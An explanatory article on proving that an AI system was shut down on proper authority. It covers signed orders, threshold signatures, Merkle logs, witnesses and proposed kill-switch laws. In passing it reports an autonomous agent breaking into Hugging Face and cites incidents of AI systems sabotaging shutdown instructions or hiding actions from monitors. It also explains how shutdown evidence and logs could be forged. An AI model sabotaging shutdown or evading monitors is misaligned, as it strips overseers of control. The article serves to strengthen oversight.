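# Witness attestation of authorised shutdowns of AI systems

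## What has to be proved when an AI system is shut down

Witness attestation of an authorised shutdown means collecting signed statements from several people, organisations and devices when an AI system is shut down. Someone who was not present can then check that the order came from those entitled to give it and that the machines running the system stopped. Most methods exist only as proposals, drafts or prototypes, although some of their parts, especially digital signatures, have been in everyday use for decades.

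A shutdown has to be proved because the people best placed to observe it are usually the people under suspicion. If a company is ordered to stop an AI system that has done something dangerous in its own data centre, and announces an hour later that it has complied, a regulator, a court or another state has only the company's word. The company could be lying, and even if it has done everything right, it may have no way to show it. It could also be sincerely mistaken. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published by Axios, points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

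Suppose the system runs on 100 servers, each with 8 accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of AI models), for a total of 800 chips. Five people have authority to stop the system, and a shutdown order (a signed instruction to stop named machines or a named AI service) is valid only if at least three of them sign it. The order then goes into a log that seven outside organisations check. Under the company's rules, an entry is accepted once five of the seven have countersigned it. At 10:00 three of the five people sign an order to stop all 100 servers, and at 10:05 the company reports that the servers have stopped.

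### Roles, and two kinds of witness

Several parties have a hand in this, and it helps to fix their names.

- An authoriser is a person or body whose signature counts towards approving a shutdown order. The example has five.
- The issuer is the component that sends the approved order out. It may belong to someone other than the authorisers.
- The enforcement point is the component that receives the order and can carry it out, such as the cluster manager (the software that starts and stops jobs on the servers) or a power controller.
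- The operator is the organisation that runs the machines.
- A log witness is an independent party who countersigns the state of the log after checking that nobody has removed or rewritten anything in it.
- An independent observer is a party outside the control of both the issuer and the enforcement point who observes whether the machines stopped.
- The verifier is whoever checks the evidence afterwards.

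"Witness" can mean either a log witness or an independent observer, and the two provide different evidence. By 10:03 five log witnesses may have countersigned the entry that contains the order, but they have not checked the servers, and their signatures would be the same if all 800 accelerators were still running. An engineer reading a power meter outside the building can see consumption collapse at 10:04 but cannot tell who ordered the shutdown, or whether anyone did. A verifier who wants to know that an authorised order stopped the machines needs both kinds of evidence and a way to link them.

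A witness with a separate name is still not independent if the operator can change its records. For example, an operator's security team might hold its own signing key and keep its own records, but it cannot corroborate the operator's account if the operator's administrators can edit the database where those records are stored.

### Six facts behind the word "stopped"

The most careful treatment of the problem so far comes from Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft of this kind lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and this one, from August 2026, expires on 3 March 2027. Abak, an independent researcher, wrote it about instructions to AI agents, meaning programs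 in which a model plans and takes actions on its own. The reasoning carries over to whole data centres with little change. Abak separates six facts:

1. Someone decided that the system must stop.
2. The issuer drew up the order and emitted it.
3. The order crossed the last boundary that the issuer controls.
4. The intended enforcement point received the order and matched it against what the issuer sent.
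5. The enforcement point applied the order or refused it.
6. Someone observed the control effect, which is the change the order was meant to cause, such as the machines no longer computing.

Each step can fail separately, so evidence for one of these facts does not prove a later one unless the parties have specified and checked a link between them.

A decision can exist without an order. If the issuing program crashes after the third signature arrives but before writing the message, all three signatures are valid but no order has been sent. Abak therefore does not count an order as dispatched while it exists only in a program's memory or in the issuer's own queue.

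An order can also fail to leave the issuer's premises. The issuer's program writes "sent" in a local file and passes the message to the outgoing gateway, where a badly configured firewall drops it. The entry is made in good faith, but the people waiting at the data centre never receive the order.

A shutdown order may be sent but never arrive. Suppose a message service run by a third company replies "queued" while the cluster manager is offline for an update. Abak treats that reply as evidence only about the message service, not about any later step. The order may also be changed on the way. If an intruder changes "100 servers" to "10 servers" but keeps the order's reference number, the records at both ends will have the same number. Abak therefore requires every record to carry a fingerprint of the order's content as well as the reference number.

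The cluster manager may receive an order intact but refuse it because one of the three authorisers' keys is on a list of withdrawn keys. Under Abak, enforcement points should distinguish at least four outcomes: the order was applied, it was refused, it was processed but changed nothing, or the outcome is unknown. If the record is missing, nobody may assume that the enforcement point applied the order.

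The last gap, between applying an order and its effect, is the one that an honest operator is most likely to overlook. In a cluster of 100 servers, for example, the cluster manager could stop every job it started and correctly report that it applied the order, while 32 accelerators keep computing on four servers where an engineer launched copies of the model by hand, outside the manager's control. Abak therefore calls for a statement about the effect to name the observer, the method, the target, the condition observed and the period. "The system is off" would not meet this standard. "No accelerator in these 100 servers drew more than idle power between 10:10 and 11:10, by the readings of this meter" would, although it doesn't cover what happens after 11:10.

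A verifier also cannot safely infer the earlier steps of a shutdown from the later ones. If no acknowledgement from the cluster manager has arrived by the deadline, the verifier can record that fact, but it cannot conclude that the order never arrived. The acknowledgement may be late or lost, or someone may have suppressed it. Stopped machines do not prove that an order stopped them either, since a power failure at 09:55 would have stopped all 100 servers before anyone signed the order. To rule that out, the verifier needs times from clocks it has reason to trust, because matching reference numbers and fingerprints do not show which event came first.

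Abak deliberately does not define how authorisation works or decide whether an order is lawful or sensible, so even complete evidence for the six facts would leave open whether the people who made the decision had the right to. The work is also at an early stage. Its experimental software gave the expected result on all 12 of its own test bundles, but Abak states that this establishes no deployed end-to-end use. A newer trial version has no working component that produces the records and no independent audit. The case for keeping the six facts separate rests on failures like the ones above, which any engineer who has run a large cluster will find familiar, and does not depend on the software.

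### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Most of the records in question rely on the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The "fingerprint" in Abak's records is a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A cluster manager that receives an order for 10 servers with the genuine hash of an order for 100 can therefore detect the change.

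Matching hashes show that two pieces of data are the same, but not that the order was genuine or correct. A hash also hides its input poorly when there are few possible inputs. If an observer publishes the hash of either "stopped" or "running", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how the two fit together. Let the public key be the pair (3, 33) and the private key the number 7, and suppose that the hash of the shutdown order comes out as 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

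4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power 3, using only the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4 after division by 33.

The result equals the hash of the order, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the order and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Forging a signature requires the private key, 7, and working that out from the public key requires the two prime factors of 33. These are easy to find (3 and 11), so the toy example is useless in practice. Real RSA keys commonly replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored a properly made one of that size. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.

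A valid signature shows a verifier only that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly these bytes. The verifier needs a separate reason to believe that the key belongs to a particular authoriser, and a thief who has copied the key can make signatures that pass every check. When an observer signs "the servers have stopped", the signature shows who made the claim but, as Abak observes, does not show that the signer saw that the servers had stopped.

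A Merkle tree lets a single hash cover a whole list of records. Suppose a log has four records, A, B, C and D, where C is the shutdown order. The log operator hashes each record, then hashes the results for A and B together and does the same for C and D. Finally, the operator hashes those two results together to get the root. Changing one character in any of the four records changes the root.

The construction also lets the log operator prove that a record is in the log with only a few hashes. To show that C is there, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. The verifier does not need to see the other three records. The number of hashes in such a proof grows very slowly with the size of the log, and a log of 1,048,576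 records requires 20.

When a log witness countersigns the root of a Merkle tree, that one signature covers every record in the tree. The log operator can then issue a log receipt, a signed acknowledgement that a record has entered the log. These measures protect the record from later tampering but don't ensure that it is accurate, so a false report that 100 servers have stopped would be as well protected as a true one.

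### Why lawmakers have begun to ask

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put forward the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill on shutting down AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

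The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Anadolu Agency stressed in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* that the company itself would carry out the order and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

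The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the operating data that the system records about itself). The company must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review, and may subpoena documents and testimony. The bill does not require a cryptographic signature on the order, a tamper-evident log, or a witness from outside the company and the government.

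In its confirmation, the company claims one of Abak's six facts, that the enforcement point applied the order. Inspectors could go further and observe the order's effect. They would be independent of the company, but they would work for the department that issued the order. That may be good enough for the department's own purposes. It is less satisfactory for a court hearing the company's appeal, or for a foreign government.

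Other outsiders might see very little. The bill exempts non-public information submitted by a company from freedom-of-information laws. It also requires the Secretary to send Congress a report covering the incident, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but the report does not have to include the result of the compliance check. The public could therefore have to trust the department instead of the company.

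The reliance on telemetry is another weakness. The incidents that would allow the Secretary to act include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or concealing its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and data from the affected machines is least trustworthy in those cases. Stronger rules could go in the voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which the bill requires the government to publish within 180 days. Companies might welcome such rules, because violating the bill's emergency provisions could cost them up to $20 million a day, and they would want better evidence of a shutdown than their own assurance.

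H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed new cosponsors as late as 5 October but no roll-call votes. On 26 November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it with the developers. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that the bill was too broad and asked whether doctors would have to build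 a switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Because the developer would both authorise and carry out a shutdown, the whole process could take place inside one company, where outside evidence is scarcest.

California has come closest to asking for an outside check. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directs a state agency to advise him by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to state law. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones) and have an independent verification organisation continually check that it works. These organisations are to be certified by the state under a law that Newsom signed earlier in September, and the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. Oregon is at an earlier stage. On 23 September,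 its governor ordered work on safeguards for the state's own AI purchases, which MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* notes includes considering a kill switch for certain systems.

Unlike the House bill, Newsom's proposal would involve an independent party, but it concerns the switch rather than proof of a completed shutdown. A verification organisation could test the switch every month and find that it works, but its reports would not show whether anyone used it on the day of an emergency, on whose authority, or whether the shutdown reached all 100 servers. The proposal in the order does not specify any form of evidence, such as signatures or logs.

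The case for H.R. 9917 also emphasises capability. One supporter, in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, complained that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. It is reasonable to guarantee that ability first, but if the laws require nothing more, the evidence from a real shutdown will be whatever the operator happened to keep.

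OpenAI's procedure shows how hard that evidence could be to interpret. Axios reports that, under the version adopted after the Hugging Face incident, an AI monitor reads the chain of thought of OpenAI's agents (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

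Under a rule like this, no group of authorisers has to sign an order for the particular case, because the standing rule authorises the pause. Someone checking afterwards would need to see the rule as it stood that day, the time of the alert, and a trustworthy record that nobody declared a false alarm in the next half hour. If the procedure becomes fully autonomous, there may be no human decision that day to document, and the proof of authority would have to come from whoever approved the rule in advance. OpenAI also claims, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may well be right, but the claim rests on the company's own account of its system.

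## Proving that the right people ordered the shutdown

In the example, three of the five authorisers sign an order at 10:00 to stop all 100 servers. A verifier who receives that order weeks later has to work out exactly what the three signed, whether their keys were valid at the time, and whether anyone has altered the order or sent it twice. Cryptography works well for these checks if the order contains the right information, but it is much less help in establishing whether the three were entitled to give the order.

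### What a shutdown order contains

The words "stop the servers" make a poor order even with three valid signatures under them. They do not name the servers, and anyone who keeps a copy can send it again after the company has restarted them. Abak leaves the format of an order to others. A workable one for the example would need at least these six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What it guards against |
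|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A long random number, never used before | Someone sending the same order twice |
| Target | The 100 servers, by serial number | Someone redirecting the order to other machines |
| Action | Stop | Someone turning it into a different instruction |
| Reason | The incident number and a short description | Later disputes about why the authorisers acted |
| Issue time | 10:00 | Someone signing with a revoked key |
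| Expiry time | 10:15 | Someone delivering an old order after a restart |

All six fields have to lie under the signature, because anyone can change an unsigned field without invalidating it.

An expiry time alone does not prevent replay, in which someone resends a genuine old message. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, submitted the same validly signed record 1,000 times within its 300-second validity period. A program that checked only the time accepted all 1,000 copies. When the program also kept a list of the identifiers it had already accepted, it accepted only the first copy. Honest senders also resend orders, for instance when an acknowledgement goes missing, so Abak asks for a way to tell delivery attempts apart while the order keeps the same identifier.

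The target field protects against substitution because all three signatures fail if anyone changes the list of servers. But the field has to identify the servers precisely. If the target is given as "all servers in hall 2" and an engineer moves four of them to hall 3, the order covers a different set of servers, but its wording and hash stay the same. Abak allows an order to contain a rule like this instead of a list, but only if others can later reconstruct the same set of targets from it and the set is fixed before anyone looks at which machines responded.

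The issue time helps a verifier decide whether to accept an order signed with a revoked key, but a signer can falsify it. Suppose that an authoriser loses her key on Monday and the company revokes it at noon. Orders she signed on Sunday should stay valid, but anything signed with the key on Tuesday should fail. The verifier therefore compares the time on the order with the time of revocation. A thief who signs an order on Tuesday can get around this check by dating it Sunday. The enforcement point will reject the backdated order if it refuses anything dated more than a few minutes earlier, but a verifier who reads the order a month later needs evidence of its age from someone other than the signer, such as a log that outsiders have countersigned.

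Strict time limits can block genuine orders when clocks are wrong. Fernandez also shifted the clocks in his tests, and his program accepted every record that was 299 seconds off and refused every record that was 301 seconds off. Under the same rule, a cluster manager whose clock runs six minutes fast would refuse a genuine emergency order that had just arrived. That refusal would leave the 800 accelerators in the example running, whereas the AI agents in Fernandez's setting had already halted and would stay halted.

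### Getting the same bytes every time

A signature covers bytes, and the same order can take many forms as bytes. Programs commonly exchange data as JSON, a text format made of names and values. These two lines mean the same thing to any program that reads JSON:

`{"action":"stop","servers":100}`

`{ "servers": 100, "action": "stop" }`

The two versions have completely different hashes. If an authoriser signs the upper version and a program later rewrites it as the lower one, the signature check fails even though nobody has tampered with the order, which could block a genuine order during an emergency.

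The usual remedy is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives each piece of data exactly one form. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) removes all spaces between elements, sorts the names and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Both lines above then become the upper one. The scheme, also known as RFC 8785, has several open-source implementations but is not an official internet standard.

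The scheme forbids duplicate names, because if a shutdown order had two "target" fields, one program might use the first and another the last. It recommends writing very long whole numbers as text, because JSON programs often store numbers in a form that rounds them. For example, 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992, so two orders with those numbers as identifiers would appear to have the same identifier. The scheme does not sort lists, so the same 100 serial numbers in a different sequence produce a different hash.

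People can make mistakes even with a published scheme. Fernandez uses JCS and describes it as sorting field names by Unicode code point (the number that Unicode assigns to each character), but Rundgren and colleagues specify sorting by UTF-16 code units, which are numbered differently. The two orders are the same for names in plain English letters but can differ for names with rare characters such as emoji. A designer can avoid the problem by using only plain English letters in field names.

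Before acting on a signed order, a program should check that the order is well-formed JSON, then that it follows the agreed rules for such orders, and then that its signature is valid. Under the scheme, the process must stop if any check fails.

### The registry of authorisers

To check a signature, the verifier looks up the authoriser's public key in a registry that lists each authoriser, their key and any revocation date. Fernandez treats the registry as read-only for the system under control. Changing it requires a separate signed decision by a human.

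In one of his tests, Fernandez registered a wrong public key for a signer called Alice and submitted 1,000 records that she had properly signed. The program refused all of them, which he counts as a success. But the test leaves out the more dangerous case, in which an intruder registers his own public key under Alice's name and then signs as Alice. The signature check would accept his signature, and the program would refuse the real Alice's order to stop the servers. The registry of public keys therefore needs as much protection as the signers' private keys, and a verifier should work from a dated copy that the operator could not have edited.

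### Three ways to combine approvals

The company in the example requires three approvals, and its authorisers can give them in at least three ways.

**Separate signatures.** Each authoriser signs the same canonical bytes with their own private key. With Ed25519, a widely used scheme, each signature takes 64 bytes. The verifier checks each signature against the registry and counts the different people who signed, so that one authoriser cannot approve more than once. The verifier learns exactly who signed. The authorisers do not need to coordinate, and if one drops out, another can sign instead.

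**Multi-signatures.** In BLS, a scheme that Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *BLS Signatures*, set out in a draft specification, several signatures on the same order collapse into one. The signing software first turns the order into a point Q on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Authorisers with secret numbers a, b and c then produce the signatures aQ, bQ and cQ. Anyone can add these up, because

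aQ + bQ + cQ = (a + b + c)Q.

The verifier adds up the three public keys in the same way. It then uses an operation called a pairing to check, without the secret numbers, that the combined signature matches the combined key.

A combined BLS signature takes 48 bytes with 96-byte public keys, or 96 bytes with 48-byte public keys. Boneh and colleagues recommend the 48-byte keys when combining signatures. The verifier needs to know whose keys to add, so it still learns who signed. With three signers, combining saves about 100 bytes, which doesn't matter, but a hundred separate signatures would take 6,400 bytes and the combined one would still take 96.

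Adding public keys together allows a rogue-key attack. Suppose two honest authorisers have the public keys A and B. A dishonest third authoriser picks a secret number x, works out the matching public key X, and registers X − A − B as his key. The three registered keys add up to X, so he can produce the "joint" signature of all three by himself with x. The draft offers several defences. In the one best suited to many people signing the same order, each authoriser must prove at registration that they know the secret number for their public key. The attacker cannot do this, because he does not know the secret number for X − A − B.

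*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies a threshold signature scheme that gives a group one public key. FROST splits the matching private key among the members so that any three of them, but no fewer, can sign together.

The splitting relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Let the group's secret be 7, and hide it in the formula 7 + 2x + x². The five authorisers receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The secret is the value at x = 0. Authorisers 1, 2 and 3 could recover it with fixed multipliers that depend only on which of them take part:

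3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 22 = 7.

Two authorisers cannot narrow down the secret at all, because for every possible secret there is a parabola through their two points. The real scheme does the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a 76-digit prime.

In FROST the three never put the secret back together. Signing takes two rounds, usually with the help of a coordinator:

1. Each participant generates two one-time random numbers and sends the coordinator public values derived from them.
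2. The coordinator sends everyone the order and the full list of these public values. Each participant checks them and returns a partial signature, made from the one-time numbers, the participant's share of the key, the multiplier and a number derived from the order.

The coordinator then adds up the partial signatures. If the number derived from the order is 2, the shares in the example contribute 60, −90 and 44, which add up to 14, the same amount a single signer with the secret 7 would contribute. The one-time numbers mask each contribution, and reusing them can reveal the key.

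The result is one 64-byte signature that any ordinary Ed25519 program can check against the group's public key. The verifier can tell that enough shares were used, but not whose they were.

This convenience has drawbacks in an emergency. A run fails if any participant's partial signature is bad or missing. Suppose each of the three people who answer in round one has a 5% chance of losing their connection before round two. The run then fails about 14% of the time, and when it does, the coordinator has to start again with someone else. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad partial signature, but the protocol does not identify people who refuse to answer. A separate protocol called ROAST can be wrapped around FROST to handle these failures.

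If a trusted dealer creates the shares, the dealer briefly holds the complete key and could secretly keep a copy and sign alone. The members can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but that procedure is more complicated and RFC 9591 does not specify it. Revocation is also harder than with separate signatures, where the company removes one name from the registry. A FROST verifier sees only the group's key and cannot tell that a dismissed authoriser took part, so the remaining members need new shares and have to destroy the old ones. RFC 9591 is an informational document, not a standard, and a large quantum computer could break FROST.

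| | Separate signatures | BLS | FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for three approvals | 192 bytes | 48 or 96 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Does the verifier learn who signed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| If a signer drops out | Another signs instead | Another signs instead | The run starts again |

### Naming the signers or protecting them

A verifier who knows who the three people are can ask whether any of them had left the company, had a financial interest in the outcome, or reported to another of the three. A court can also call them as witnesses. Neither is possible with a FROST signature alone, because it does not show who signed.

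An attacker can also use the names of the authorisers who usually sign to decide whose keys to steal and whom to threaten. Signers may face retaliation from an employer or a government that lost money because of the shutdown, and an authoriser who expects this may hesitate to sign when a shutdown is needed.

FROST hides the names from the verifier but not from the coordinator, which chooses the participants and can check each partial signature against that person's public key. The company could therefore have the coordinator deposit a sealed list of names with a court, to be opened in a dispute. RFC 9591 does not define such a record, and the court would have to trust the coordinator to keep it honestly. Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to hide signers. For a company that shuts down its own servers, separate signatures seem better because they are simple and tolerate dropouts, and their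 size does not matter here. The case for hiding names is stronger when the authorisers sit in several countries or have reason to fear the operator.

### How many signatures to require

A higher threshold makes a forged order less likely and a genuine one harder to complete. Suppose that each of the five authorisers is reachable in time with probability 0.9. The chance that at least three are reachable is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

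10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 0.991.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. The same formula covers theft. If a thief obtains each key with probability 0.01, the chance that he ends up with at least three is about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Other thresholds give quite different results:

| Signatures required | A quorum is reachable | A thief can forge a quorum |
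|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.00001 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00000005 |

These figures hold only if the five people and their keys fail independently, which they rarely do. If all five depend on one mobile network that is down 1% of the time, the chance of reaching a quorum falls from 0.991 to about 0.98, and the risk of failure more than doubles. Shared weaknesses increase the risk of theft far more. If the five keep their keys on the same model of security device, and there is one chance in 1,000 that a flaw in it exposes all the keys, a forged quorum becomes about 100 times as likely as in the table.

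Emergencies make such links more likely. An intruder who wants the servers to keep running has good reason to disable the authorisers' phones first. Three authorisers who work for the same manager can all be told not to sign. An authoriser who answers the phone at 10:00 may also want another hour to think before agreeing. A company can reduce these risks by choosing authorisers from different organisations and giving them different devices and channels of communication, but I would still treat a figure such as 0.00001 as a lower bound on the risk of forgery, not an estimate.

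The right threshold also depends on what happens when there is no quorum. If too few authorisers approve an order to stop or restart the servers, the servers stay as they are. If leaving the system running could do more harm than an outage, the company could let two authorisers stop the servers and require four to restart them. In schemes where a quorum must keep renewing a licence to run, the servers shut down when there is no quorum.

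### The Accountability Proof Block

Fernandez's own proposal, the Accountability Proof Block, deals with the restart. In his setting, an AI agent has halted because its monitoring software reports that its behaviour has drifted away from an approved baseline, and automatic recovery has not solved the problem. The agent may not change its own baseline, so a person has to let it resume, refuse, or approve a new baseline. The block records that decision in three parts:

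- The system builds an evidence block. It contains a hash of the baseline, the measured drift, the time, a random identifier, a hash of the agent's activity record and the cause of the halt.
- The person supplies a decision block with their identity, the decision, the reasons and the scope.
- The person signs both blocks together.

A program then makes five checks:

1. The signature matches the public key of the person named in the decision block.
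2. The registry lists that person.
3. Nobody had revoked the person's key by the time given in the evidence block.
4. That time falls within the permitted window, which was 300 seconds in the tests.
5. The program has not accepted the same identifier before.

Fernandez tried nine types of attack on each of 200 signed blocks, and the program caught all 1,800 attempts. Five types altered a field of the evidence, such as the time or the cause. Two replaced the signature, one with random bytes and the other with a signature from an unregistered key. Another put a different person's name on the decision, and the last presented a block after its window had closed.

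He also tested a version that requires several signatures, with the threshold set at two. An attacker who held one genuine key made 1,000 attempts using a forged signature from a second person and another 1,000 submitting the same person's signature twice. All 2,000 attempts failed.

These results show little more than that the program does what Fernandez designed it to do. He chose the attacks and ran the tests himself, in simulation. An attack that fails once because the signature does not match will fail the same way the next 999 times, so repeating it adds little evidence. Fernandez acknowledges that the security proofs rest on known properties of Ed25519 and JCS and are not new mathematics. No people took part. In a separate simulation, 1,800 of the 3,812 halts needed a "human" decision, which a programmed rule supplied. At the rule's default settings, the decision was always to resume.

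The threat model of the basic block does not cover compromised principals, meaning registered people whose keys an attacker has obtained. Raising the threshold helps only until the attacker has enough keys to meet it.

The system does not sign the evidence block, and none of the five checks compares the block with the system's records. A signer could therefore change the measured drift before signing, and the block would still pass. To catch this, a verifier would need the original baseline and activity record to compare with the hashes, and an independent copy of the measurement. For shutdown orders, it would be safer for the monitoring system to sign its evidence with its own key before any authoriser sees it.

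### Attesting the grounds for an order

An order with three valid signatures can still rest on a false belief, for example that the dangerous system runs on a particular set of 100 servers when it runs on others. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes having independent sources confirm the facts behind an action before it goes ahead. He bases this on a pharmacy that fills a prescription for a controlled drug only after separate bodies have confirmed the patient's record, the absence of dangerous interactions and the doctor's licence.

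He wrote the proposal for AI agents that deploy software or prescribe drugs, but its steps also apply to shutdowns. Someone tells a central program, the hub, that they intend to stop the 100 servers. The hub issues a random identifier for this one intention and lists the required confirmations. The security team might confirm the incident, the inventory system might confirm that the dangerous model runs on these servers, and a hospital that uses the service might confirm that it has switched to a backup. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier, its own name and an expiry time.

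The hub checks every signature, checks that each answer has the right identifier and has not expired, and looks for missing answers. It then applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts, and refuses by default. Because each answer belongs to one declared intention, nobody can reuse last month's confirmation for today's order. A completed action also produces a signed record that can serve as a condition for the next one, so a company could require proof of an orderly shutdown before any restart.

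Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and illustrates it with worked examples, not trials. He acknowledges three limits. A dishonest source, or a thief with its key, can confirm something false. A fact can change between the check and the action, and a short expiry time reduces this risk without removing it. The hub also cannot verify that the declared intention is the real one, so a manager could order a properly documented shutdown to destroy evidence.

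Refusing by default is the greatest difficulty for an emergency shutdown. If three sources each answer in time with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, requiring all three answers as well as a quorum lowers the chance of authorisation from 0.991 to about 0.96. The hospital could also block the shutdown by not answering. It seems wiser to require such confirmations before a restart but let an emergency stop go ahead without them, recording which answers were missing.

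### What a valid quorum leaves open

Three valid signatures show that three registered keys signed the order, but not that the company had the authority to register those people or that they had the authority to stop these particular servers. Fernandez designed his block to record that a named person made the decision, and left other systems to establish whether that person was entitled to make it.

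A signature does not show whether the authoriser was coerced, because someone who signs at gunpoint produces the same 64 bytes as someone who signs freely. A threshold of three signatures makes coercion harder, since an attacker must threaten three people, but it helps less if they all sit in the same room.

Deceiving an authoriser can be easier than coercing one. An intruder who controls the authoriser's screen may make it show an order for 10 servers while the device signs one for 100. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate a message before signing, so that they do not approve whatever someone sends them. For a shutdown, that means displaying the order on a device that the operator does not control. Even then, the order may be genuine but based on an invented incident. Fernandez's proof allows for an intruder who can write any evidence he likes, and shows only that he cannot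 sign the decision himself. It does not rule out an honest person believing the false evidence and signing.

A board resolution, a contract or an appointment under a statute can supply part of the proof by establishing who chose the authorisers, which machines they may stop, under what conditions and for how long. Suppose a board resolution lets any three of the five authorisers stop servers in hall 2 after a security incident, but they sign an order covering 100 servers, of which only 60 are in hall 2. The signatures are valid for all 100, but the resolution supports the order for only the 60 in hall 2. A verifier can discover this only by comparing the order with the resolution.

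The authority to order a shutdown may also come from outside the company. H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. Signatures from three company officers would show that the company approved the shutdown, but a court reviewing the Secretary's decision would need the Secretary's order and the findings behind it.

To make such documents easier to check, the company could add a hash of the resolution to each authoriser's entry in the registry. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a more formal version for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the user signs a record containing the limits of the agent's authority, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions, and publishes it to an append-only log. For a shutdown, the board or ministry that appoints the authorisers would sign and publish the record. Publishing it in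 advance would stop the company from inventing an appointment after the event, but would not make a defective appointment valid, for instance if too few directors attended the meeting. Whether a court accepts the record as a delegation depends on the applicable law.

People affected by a shutdown also need to know where to challenge it. Signed permissions and receipts don't have to include this information. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026), another early draft, addresses this omission. A delegation document could name the court or regulator that hears objections and set a deadline for them. It could also require each authoriser to confirm the order in person a day later, giving anyone who signed under threat or on false information an early chance to say so.

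## Shutdown logs and the witnesses who countersign them

Signed orders and delegation records are of little use to a verifier if the company can replace them later. A log should prevent that by making any changes visible. How well it does so depends on who else checks it.

### A log kept by the operator alone

HaltProof, open-source software by Rudrendu Paul and Sourav Nandy, shuts down computing clusters and keeps a signed record of each shutdown. It passes commands to three tools that operators already use: Slurm, which schedules jobs on a cluster; Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines; and IPMI, which can cut a server's power remotely. Each record lists the servers, the commands and their results, the times, and the name of the person running HaltProof. The software adds each record to a file on the operator's own machine.

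Each record also contains a sequence number and the hash of the record before it, which links the records into a hash chain. If someone deletes the sixth of eight records, the 10:00 shutdown, the numbers jump from 5 to 7, and the seventh record contains the hash of a record that is no longer there. HaltProof detects the deletion by checking the whole chain. Checking each record separately would miss it, because the seven remaining signatures are still valid.

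Anyone who holds the signing key can alter a record without being detected by the chain's checks. For example, they can rewrite the sixth record, sign it again, put its new hash into the seventh, sign that, and do the same for the eighth. The new chain passes every check. An intruder without the key can sign a whole chain with a new key instead. Each record carries the public key needed to check it, so this chain also passes unless the verifier supplies a trusted key for comparison.

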